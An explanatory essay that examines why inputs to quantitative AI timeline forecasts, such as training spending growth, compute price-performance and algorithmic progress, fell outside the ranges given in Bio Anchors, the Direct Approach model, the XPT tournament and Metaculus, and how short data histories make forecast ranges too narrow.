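# Why inputs to AI forecasts fell outside their stated ranges

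## What AI forecasting models take in, and what counts as a miss

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability by projecting the resources used to build them. Most treat computation as the main resource. Developers have made AI more capable largely by training it with more computation, and computation has standard units, which data and algorithms lack, as the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI pointed out in *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). The roboticist Hans Moravec took this approach in 1988, when he used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

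Two models shaped the forecasts of the early 2020s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with biology to guess how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then asked when a developer could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* addressed the same question in 2023 but estimated the required computation differently. Both models need inputs, which are numbers for such things as yearly growth in training spending. Several inputs later fell outside the ranges forecasters had published for them, mostly on the high side.

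### Dollars, operations and better algorithms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form like scientific notation. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, and outsiders can often estimate it from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page does so for ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second. If it reached 30% of that speed in practice, it would perform 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each.

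Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. To calculate it, Epoch AI multiplied a chip's speed by the number of seconds it stays in service and divided by its price. At $5,000 a chip, this gave 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023. Owners replace chips sooner when better ones arrive, so the service life in the calculation is about three years if chips get 30% faster each year and twelve if they stop improving.

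Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's main evidence for it was a study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to one from 2019. They stopped each run when the classifier matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and across the six the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. The name is a little narrow because better training data also lowers the requirement, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the measured gain to data.

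Effective compute puts these quantities together. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year, or in full:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Suppose a training run costs $60 million at the 2023 price of computation. Suppose also that spending grows 3.5× a year and price-performance 1.49× a year, the rates on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard in November 2026, and that algorithms improve 3× a year, the central figure in two of the studies Epoch AI lists.

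| | Base year | Growth per year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $60 million | 3.5× | $735 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.49× | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.2× | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 3× | 9 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 15.6× | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

The 5.2× in the middle row is close to Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×.

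These forecasts multiply their inputs, so a factor-of-two error in one input makes the product wrong by a factor of two, even if the other inputs are right. Errors in growth rates are worse because they compound. If a forecast assumes that algorithms improve 2× a year and the true rate is 3×, its estimate of effective compute will be too low by a factor of 2.25 after two years and by a factor of 58 after ten.

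Forecasters often quote growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so that rates can be added instead of multiplied. The yearly rates in the table are 0.54, 0.17 and 0.48 orders of magnitude, or about 1.2 in total. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cross that span in about 18 years at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or in about 37 years at half that rate.

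### Sampling from the ranges

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so a careful modeler gives many of them a range and works out what the ranges jointly imply, usually by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each input, with values near the middle of its range more likely. It multiplies the draws to project effective compute year by year and records when that compute passes the requirement, which is also drawn at random. It repeats this many times with new draws. The share of runs that pass the requirement by 2030 is the model's probability for 2030, which was 57% in the Direct Approach model.

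Epoch AI's published specification shows how a range becomes a distribution that a computer can draw from. Epoch's researchers gave yearly growth in spending an 80% probability of falling between 34% and 91%. They encoded this as a bell curve centered on 62.7% with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, which puts four-fifths of draws within that range. One run might draw 50% and the next 85%. Over ten years, ignoring the model's cap on spending as a share of the world economy, the first run multiplies spending by 58 and the second by 470.

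The spread in the results comes entirely from the ranges people entered. If a range is too low, drawing ten thousand samples from it won't correct the error. Cotra acknowledged this kind of gap in Bio Anchors, telling Filan that there was considerable uncertainty outside the model, though probably less than within it.

### How many misses to expect

A stated range is the interval a forecaster published for an input, together with the probability that the input would fall inside it. A miss is an observed value outside that interval. The probability matters because a value just outside an 80% range is less surprising than one just outside a 90% range. Epoch AI's ranges are mostly 80% ranges. The 90% ranges come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).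 Each participant gave a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the published range runs from the median of the low figures to the median of the high ones, so it may not match any one participant's range. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, caution against comparing it directly with Epoch's ranges.

Whether an input counts as a miss, and in which direction, also depends on which version of the range is used. In October 2023, five months after releasing the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI replaced its range for spending growth, 34% to 91% a year, with one of 146% to 246%. Growth of 140% a year would be above the original range but just below the replacement. A fair test uses whichever range was on record before the outcome was known.

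Forecasters are calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, so even calibrated forecasters miss one time in ten. Someone who gives ten independent 90% ranges has a 65% chance of at least one miss, so a single miss is little evidence of poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster would miss four or more times out of ten only about once in 80 tries. If each range has a 5% chance of falling below the true value, four or more of the ten would do so about once in 1,000 tries.

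When psychologists ask people for 90% ranges on matters such as the populations of cities, the ranges typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. A high count of misses might therefore reflect ordinary overconfidence rather than anything specific to AI. But overconfidence makes ranges too narrow, and if a narrow range is properly centered, the true value should fall below it about as often as above it. A run of true values above their ranges needs some further explanation.

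The figure of one in 1,000 also assumes that the ten inputs vary independently, which AI inputs do not. Suppose four of the ten are the cost of the largest training run, its compute, the number of AI chips sold and the electricity that data centers use. All four rise when companies spend more on AI. In the extreme case where spending alone determines them, either all four exceed their ranges or none does, so the chance of four high misses is 5%, about fifty times the chance under independence, and the four misses amount to only one piece of evidence. Some of the dependence is arithmetic. Training compute is spending multiplied by price-performance, so a forecaster who was too low on spending and right about prices will also be too low on compute.

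### Dated quantities, long-run rates and bare numbers

Discussions of failed AI forecasts often run together three situations that support quite different conclusions.

The simplest case is a forecast of a quantity for a date that has passed. For example, the XPT asked how much the developer of the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024. The outcome lies either inside the forecast range or outside it.

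Growth rates meant to hold for decades are harder to judge. The XPT also asked about spending in 2050, and from the two sets of answers Hadshar derived yearly growth of 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. Spending has grown far faster than that since. If it grew 3.5× a year from 2024 to 2026 and then stayed flat until 2050, though, it would average 10.1% a year over the 26 years, which is inside both ranges. A third year at 3.5× would raise the average to 15.6%, outside the superforecasters' range but still inside the experts'. Hardly anyone expects spending to stay flat that long, so the early data put these ranges in serious doubt but do not yet make them misses. The same is true of the rates in Bio Anchors, which Cotra set for 2025 to 2100. But a rate can be right on average over 75 years and still produce a badly wrong date if most of the growth comes at the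 start.

Some estimates have no range at all. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double about every two and a half years, and used a fixed halving time for algorithmic progress in each of the biological comparisons. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that such core variables were "static singular values rather than distributions". We can measure how far a single number was from the true value, but we can't count it as a miss, because its author gave no range. The lack of a range also doesn't show that the author felt certain. Cotra wrote of having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change the figure.

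### Error bars on the outcome

The observed values used to check forecasts are also estimates, and some are very rough. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, counting only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million. Estimates based on chip rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on used-up value. If a forecaster had given $100 million as the upper limit for the cost of such a run, the $40 million figure would fall within that limit, but the $800 million figure would be eight times the limit.

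Compute estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative", which means the 90% range runs from 1/31 of the central value to 31 times that value.

Growth rates are often more certain than the levels they are calculated from, because an error that affects every model in the same proportion cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4× a year by their preferred method and 2.5× a year by rental prices, although the two methods' estimates of the costs themselves differed by a factor of two.

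Algorithmic progress is the exception because measurements of it disagree by more than most forecasts do, so whether a forecast missed depends on which measurement is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's wider 2026 collection of estimates runs from about 1.1× to 300×, and Anson Ho, who compiled it, offered a best guess of 10× with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. A forecast that topped out at 4× a year missed if the rate was Ho's best guess, but not if it was the 3× used in the worked example.

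### Five candidate causes

Inputs could have exceeded the top of their ranges for five reasons. Forecasters based some ranges on only a few years of data, too few to show how much a trend can vary. Each unit of compute may have started to yield more capability, which would have made it worth buying more compute. The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 preceded a rise in spending unlike any in the earlier data. Forecasts and demonstrations of AI may have persuaded people to invest, raising the spending that forecasters were trying to predict. Finally, the thing being measured sometimes changed between the forecast and the outcome. For example, chipmakers began storing each number in fewer bits, which let a chip perform more operations per second, but these operations were not equivalent to the old ones.

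## The misses to be explained

The forecasts discussed here come from Bio Anchors, the XPT, the Direct Approach model and Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public. Some of them held, so listing only the failures would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

Three of the XPT's questions concern inputs to the two models. Question 46 asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 47 asked for the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion operations a second) on a widely used processor. Question 48 asked by what factor the training efficiency of image classifiers would have improved since AlexNet. Only 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters answered each of these questions. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before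 OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units.

If a forecaster gave no range, the table shows their single figure, and the verdict is only whether it was too high or too low.

| Forecast | Date made | Stated range | Observed value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run by end of 2024 (XPT superforecasters) | October 2022 | $10–70 million (90%); median $35 million | At least $178 million | High miss |
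| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 (Cotra) | 2020 | None; $1 billion | About $400 million by July 2026 | Too high |
| Cost of the largest training run (Metaculus) | By December 2024 | $60–214 million (50%) | $178 million | Held |
| Yearly growth in spending (Direct Approach) | May 2023 | 34–91.4% (80%) | 140% since 2016 (95% interval 100–210%); about 100% since GPT-4 | High miss, but narrow since GPT-4 |
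| Yearly growth in spending, 2024–2050 (XPT superforecasters) | October 2022 | 6.4–11% (90%) | As above | Far too low so far; not due until 2050 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2024 (XPT superforecasters) | October 2022 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ (90%) | 6 × 10¹⁷, or more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸, depending on the method | Unsettled |
| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar, 2025–2100 (Cotra) | 2020 | None; 32% | 49% since 2023 | Somewhat low so far |
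| Yearly algorithmic gain, 2025–2100 (Cotra) | 2020 | None; 1.2× to 1.4×, depending on the biological comparison | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) | Too low so far |
| Yearly algorithmic gain (Direct Approach) | May 2023 | 1.6–4.5× or 2.2–5.6× (80%) | 3× or 10×, depending on the estimate | Held at 3×, high miss at 10× |
| Yearly algorithmic gain in image classification, 2024–2030 (XPT superforecasters) | October 2022 | 1.2–1.6× (90%) | No recent measurement | Unsettled |
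| Largest training run in petaFLOPS-days (Metaculus) | Probably by early 2022 | 7,700–37,300 (50%) | 13,500 | Held |
| Yearly growth in the largest training run's compute, to 2025 (Metaculus professionals) | Late 2022 | None; 2.3× | 5× (90% range 4× to 6×) | Too low |

### The cost of the largest run

The XPT's $35 million median and $70 million upper limit for 2024 were both far too low. Metaculus recorded a result of $178 million for its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be*. It had posted that result by December 2024, so the figure is for 2024 or an earlier year. The highest cost to date can only rise, so it was at least $178 million at the end of 2024, five times the superforecasters' median and two and a half times the top of their range. If the figure is based on chip rental prices, the method Cottier and colleagues prefer would put the same run at about half as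 much, or $89 million, which is still above $70 million.

Epoch AI's estimates imply a similar amount. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1× for Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.4× a year since 2016. Applying that rate to the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 over the 21 months from the model's release to the end of 2024 gives about $185 million, or $135 million to $290 million across the interval. These figures cover hardware and energy but exclude staff costs, as did question 46.

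The cost question seems to have no official verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had known outcomes, and gives no outcome for this one. The question's rules call for a panel of experts if no authoritative source exists.

The median may have been too low on the day the tournament closed. Hadshar pointed out in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in August 2022. Outsiders didn't know this in October 2022, and $50 million was still inside the group's range. The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters, with a median of $60 million, though fewer than 20 of the 89 answered.

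Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025, by contrast, was too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. That record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to about $400 million. The chart counts only the hardware value a run uses up, whereas Cotra used rental prices, which give figures about twice as high. Doubling the record gives about $800 million in mid-2026, still below the $1 billion Cotra forecast for a year earlier.

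Cotra knew that the forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 assumed very fast growth. Spending would have to double about every six months, which would turn $1 million into $1 billion in five years. The forecast also had a conservative version, at $300 million, and in 2022 Cotra lowered the probability of a $1 billion run by 2025.

A cost in the low hundreds of millions was far above the XPT range and well below Cotra's figure. Some XPT participants forecast fast growth based on Cotra's report, but the median forecast stayed close to those of participants who applied a modest multiple to current costs. Some people in 2022 could therefore imagine spending on this scale, so the XPT miss needs a different explanation.

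### Growth in spending

The Direct Approach range for spending growth, 34% to 91.4% a year, looks like a clear miss against Epoch AI's later estimates. One estimate is 2.4× a year, or 140% growth, and even the bottom of its interval, 2.0×, is 100% growth. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time equivalent to 2.8× a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard now shows 3.5×.

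However, most of the period behind the 2.4× rate had already passed when Epoch AI set its range in May 2023. The rate is therefore better evidence that the range was below past growth than that spending sped up afterward. Poleg's chart is more informative about the years since. Tenfold growth in the 40 months from GPT-4 to July 2026 is 2.0× a year, or 100%, just above the range. But "roughly tenfold" might mean eightfold, which would be 87% a year, inside the range.

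The dollar amounts are just as close. The Direct Approach model started from spending of about $60 million in 2023. Growth of 91.4% a year brings that to $420 million in 2026, slightly more than the chart's $400 million.

The dashboard's 3.5× can't describe growth in the record cost since GPT-4, because it implies a $2.6 billion run by July 2026. It presumably covers a longer period or a wider set of models. But the chart can include only runs whose cost outsiders can estimate, so it may well be missing a more expensive one. The Direct Approach range was probably too low, but by much less than a comparison with 3.5× suggests.

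The XPT's long-run growth rates look much further off. At 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, tenfold growth takes 22 years. Their median forecast starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, so it reaches about $300 million in 2050. The record had passed that amount by July 2026.

The 95th percentile starts at $70 million, doubles every 6.7 years and reaches about $1 billion in 2050. Question 46 concerns the largest experiment up to each date, so a single run costing noticeably more than $1 billion would make the 2050 forecast a miss decades early. This test is stricter than the one on growth rates, because the forecast growth starts from a 2024 figure that was already too low.

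These errors greatly affect the dates the models produce. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Bio Anchors, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their inputs moved the Direct Approach median from 2036 to 2065. In both models, spending growth accounted for more of the change than any other replaced input.

Cotra's own assumption was that spending would double every two and a half years after 2025, growing 32% a year. Cotra based this on an estimate that a company might spend $100 billion on computation for one transformative model by 2040. Reaching that from $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to double about every two years, and Cotra then assumed slower growth until spending reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Spending has grown faster than 32% a year so far, but from a lower starting point than Cotra expected.

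### Price-performance

The rate at which computation gets cheaper has been one of the better-forecast inputs. Cotra forecast that the price would halve every two and a half years, which means a dollar buys 32% more computation each year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows a gain of 49% a year since 2023, with no error bars. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of such uneven data can't show that a rate meant to last until 2100 is wrong. The superforecasters implied a halving time of 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5, which is slower than Cotra's and further from the recent halving time of 1.7 years.

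The level of price-performance is much less certain. Cotra originally put it at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, then raised that figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. Hadshar quotes three reasons: a newer chip offered two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed, where Cotra had assumed a third. None of these corrections required a forecast about future technology, and if we take the middle of each range, they multiply to a factor of about nine, which is nearly the whole revision.

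Whether the XPT range for 2024 held depends on which Epoch AI figure one uses. Hadshar found that an Epoch AI estimate from 2023 was already above the range. But the figure Epoch AI used in the Direct Approach model, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023, is inside the range. Raising that figure by 49% gives 6 × 10¹⁷ for 2024, close to the superforecasters' median of 7 × 10¹⁷.

This might be partly luck. One XPT team conceded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data. The question was also about the retail price of a chip at release. Large buyers don't pay that price, so a forecaster could answer correctly and still be wrong about what an AI developer pays for computation.

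### Algorithmic progress

Cotra uses a fixed halving time for the compute requirement in each biological comparison. The shortest is two years and the longest is three and a half, but these two values are not a stated range for any one input. Cotra gave longer halving times to comparisons that put today's requirement very low, on the view that they leave less room for improvement.

All of these halving times are long compared with recent estimates. Ho's best guess of 10× a year means a halving about every three and a half months, and the slow end of Ho's 80% range means one every twelve months. Cotra's fastest case is 24 months, twice as long as that. Epoch AI had already estimated nine months in December 2022.

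The comparison isn't quite fair to Cotra, who was forecasting progress on a transformative task that nobody had yet trained a model to do. The historical evidence came from narrow tasks such as image classification, which had well-defined benchmarks that researchers could work on directly. Cotra expected slower progress on a general task, and so lengthened the halving times.

The highest estimates may also exaggerate the pace of algorithmic progress. A critic of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models can match these two with much less compute, which makes algorithms appear to improve faster than the most efficient ones do.

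The Direct Approach range did better, though there is some doubt about what it was. Hadshar gives it as 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in two tables and as 0.35 to 0.75 in another. A sentence quoted from Epoch AI's post supports 0.35 to 0.75, but it also gives a central estimate of 0.4, which is near the middle of 0.21 to 0.65 and oddly close to the bottom of 0.35 to 0.75. One version is probably a mistake or a correction.

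The choice between the two versions of the range rarely matters. The more conventional estimate of progress, 3× a year, is 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is inside both versions, so the range held if one accepts that estimate. Ho's estimate of 10× a year is a full order of magnitude, which is above both.

Question 48 of the XPT is harder to judge. One team calculated that the trend behind Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain would reach 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. The superforecasters expected slower progress between 2024 and 2030, with a halving time of 1.6 years (range 1.5 to 3.4). Another team noticed that nobody had submitted results to OpenAI's public table of efficiency records. Without such results, there is no good way to check the forecast, even using the rates for language models.

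### Training compute on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters also predicted the size of the largest training run in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*. One petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The median forecast was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, the middle half of the forecast ran from about 7,700 to 37,300, and the result was 13,500.

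The size of each result gives a rough date for it. The 13,500 petaFLOPS-days come to 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the usual estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, so the forecast was probably for the end of 2021 or shortly after. A later result of 31,700 petaFLOPS-days matches Google's Minerva, from 2022. A third, 321,000, is slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4, so it must date from 2023 or later.

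Metaculus has also displayed the same forecast beside a result of 321,000, but the two probably don't belong together. The forecast has the same positive score in both places, and forecasters could hardly have earned that score with a result 19 times their median. If the pairing were correct, this would be one of the worst misses in the table.

In both Metaculus forecasts that gave ranges, the outcome fell inside the range, but this is weak evidence of skill. The ranges are meant to contain the outcome only half the time, and the top of the cost range was three and a half times the bottom. The deadlines also seem to have been near, so Metaculus forecasters may have had an easier task than XPT participants, who were forecasting more than two years ahead.

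Over a longer period, Metaculus forecasters did worse. Metaculus recruited nearly 20 professional forecasters, from the most accurate 2% on the site, to predict 20 Our World in Data statistics for 2023, 2025 and later years. They expected the compute used in the largest training run to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3× a year, for at least the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5× a year since 2020.

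If the largest training run had grown 2.3× a year from Minerva's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, it would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times as much. The professionals mentioned that growth could be faster, but they associated this with AI systems that improve themselves.

### The same forecasters on other questions

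XPT participants may simply have been cautious about how fast technology in general would move, and their other AI forecasts fit this explanation. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had assigned a 2.3% probability.

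On climate technology, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had overestimated progress. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. General caution about technology would have led them to underestimate progress here too, so their low forecasts for AI need an explanation specific to AI.

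## Ranges drawn from short histories

Some of the misses may have a statistical cause that has nothing to do with AI. Forecasters usually project an input by measuring how fast it has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. A few years of data give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows with each year of the projection. A range that leaves out this error will be too narrow.

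Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide a range drawn from a short history should be and checked the answer against the cost histories of 53 technologies.

### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond use the logarithm of a technology's cost because it moves in equal steps when the cost changes by the same percentage each year. In their model, the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and they are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's log cost.

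Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants to forecast τ years ahead. The natural estimate of the trend is the average of the m changes. Each change contains a shock with variance K², so the average has variance K²/m. The forecaster then multiplies the estimated trend by τ, which also multiplies its error by τ, so the variance of the error becomes K²τ²/m.

Meanwhile, τ new shocks will arrive before the forecast date. They are independent of one another, so their variances add up to K²τ. They are also independent of the past shocks that distorted the estimate, so the total is:

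error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The second comes from estimating the trend, and it is larger than the first whenever the forecast covers more years than the data do.

Suppose K is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so a typical shock doubles or halves the quantity, and the forecast is for five years ahead.

| What the forecaster knows | τ + τ²/m | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% range around the forecast |
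|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trend | 5 | 0.67 | 13 times lower to 13 times higher |
| Ten years of data | 7.5 | 0.82 | 22 times lower to 22 times higher |
| Four years of data | 11.25 | 1.0 | 45 times lower to 45 times higher |

A forecaster with four years of data who uses the range in the top row will think it has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, when the real chance is 73%.

Even the bottom row is too narrow if the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same four years. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. If the estimate of K is 0.3, the 90% range is a factor of about 230 in each direction with four years of data, and a factor of 32 with ten.

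A K of 0.3 is high for computer hardware. Converted to orders of magnitude, Farmer and Lafond's estimates are about 0.10 for transistors, 0.14 for hard disks and 0.17 for memory chips. DNA sequencing, at 0.36, is the only technology in their data with a K above 0.3.

### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only data from before it. Their technologies included transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each one, they estimated the trend from five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and did it again. They could pool the errors from the resulting 6,391 forecasts because the formula puts errors from different technologies and forecast horizons on a common scale.

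The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value, which made a typical error about 1.4 times the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They could match the observed errors by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year. But estimates from the individual histories were nearer 25%, so the 1.4 is best treated as an empirical correction whose cause is uncertain.

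Errors kept shrinking as the histories were lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as fast as one would expect if each technology's trend stayed the same. If old data had been misleading, the longer histories would have given worse forecasts.

The test was a little easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole history. A forecaster at the start of that history could not have known which ones those would be.

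### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that the past trend will continue. Suppose a cost has grown 1.6× a year for ten years with a K of 0.1, and growth then jumps to 4× a year. After five years the cost will be about two orders of magnitude above the forecast. The formula's standard deviation is 0.27 orders of magnitude, so the forecast will be off by more than seven standard deviations. More data from before the jump would only narrow the range.

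Trends in technology costs sometimes break, and Farmer and Lafond's data include several cases. They did not model these breaks, but the breaks contributed to the forecast errors they measured, so the factor of 1.4 partly allows for them. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

That conclusion is about costs. Farmer and Lafond suspected that a technology's production is more likely than its cost to depart from steady exponential growth. Spending on AI training is probably more like production, because a few companies can decide to multiply it within a year or two. Farmer and Lafond's results are therefore a better guide to the price of computation than to the cost of the largest training run.

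A more elaborate model may not help much. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that in the vast majority of cases, the law's errors and those of a simple time trend have the same sign and a similar size.

### The plateau in training costs

The XPT's forecasts of training cost are an example of reasoning from a short history. In the rationales Hadshar quotes, one team argued that the cost had stayed near $10 million for several years. It noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind announced in December 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from April 2022, had cost about the same.

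Another team noted that the largest training run would have had to cost $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021 to stay on the older, faster trend, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. The team also had good reason to distrust that trend, which by its calculation would have put the cost at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

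But costs wouldn't necessarily stay near $10 million. The two extrapolations differed by more than four orders of magnitude, while the superforecasters' range of $10–70 million spans less than one.

We can roughly estimate what the formula would have given from a history of $10 million for AlphaZero, $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $10 million for PaLM. The trend is flat and K is about 0.3, though three points are far too few to estimate K reliably. The history covers 4.3 years, and the forecast covers the 2.7 years from PaLM to the end of 2024.

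If we treat the flat trend as certain, the top of the 90% range is $65 million. Allowing for uncertainty about the trend raises it to about $110 million. If errors are 1.4 times the predicted size, as they were in Farmer and Lafond's tests, the top is about $290 million, above the $178 million that Metaculus recorded. A forecaster using that range would have put the probability of a cost above $178 million at about 8%.

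The superforecasters' limit of $70 million is close to the figure calculated by treating the plateau as certain. This may be a coincidence, because their median of $35 million was already well above the plateau and there is no sign that anyone used such a formula.

The plateau also depended on the choice of starting point. The average of a series of yearly changes depends only on the first and last values, so an unusually expensive first model makes growth look slow. The cost did not grow from AlphaZero to PaLM, but it grew about 1.5× a year from GPT-3 to PaLM.

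Some participants had other reasons to expect low spending, such as a shortage of text to train on and cost-cutting at Meta and Google. These reasons concern whether the trend would change, so they need assessing separately from the data on past costs.

### Which price trend to extend

Cotra faced a similar choice with the price of computation, which had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. In the passages Hadshar quotes, Cotra thought the recent trend "probably more informative than older data", other things being equal, because chipmaking might be running into diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in hardware type. Cotra therefore thought it unwise to extend ten years of slow progress over a period several times as long.

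A single new chip also influenced the decision. A technical advisor told Cotra that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, improved on the V100 enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of about 3.5. One chip can noticeably change an estimate based on only ten years of data. If price-performance doubled every 3.5 years from 2008 to 2018 and the A100 then offered 2.5 times as much computation per dollar in 2020, the doubling time for the whole period falls to 2.9 years.

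Errors in the data also matter more over short periods. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, tried to measure how fast hardware prices had fallen in the preceding few years and found conflicting numbers everywhere. Grace (2017) observed that when a long trend covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, it hardly matters if each point is uncertain by as much as three.

Errors in individual prices matter a great deal when the history covers only a few years. If each price is typically off by 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.6, the error in the yearly trend is 0.03 orders of magnitude over ten years and 0.09 over three. Cotra assumed a trend of only 0.12, so errors in a three-year history could hide most of it. In AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace concluded only that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual".

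Longer histories give very different estimates. In one estimate that AI Impacts reviewed, computation became ten times cheaper every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, which means price-performance doubled every 1.2 years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached about 0.93 years when the post was written. According to the post, recent data cover only one type of hardware, such as graphics chips, and progress within any one type eventually slows.

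Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every two and a half years, a rate between the recent trend and the older one. It has since doubled about every 1.7 years, though that estimate rests on three years of uneven data. This is faster than Cotra assumed but slower than the trend of the 1980s and 1990s. Some XPT participants relied more on recent data. One team cited a tenfold improvement every ten years, or a doubling every three years, and others expected progress to slow further.

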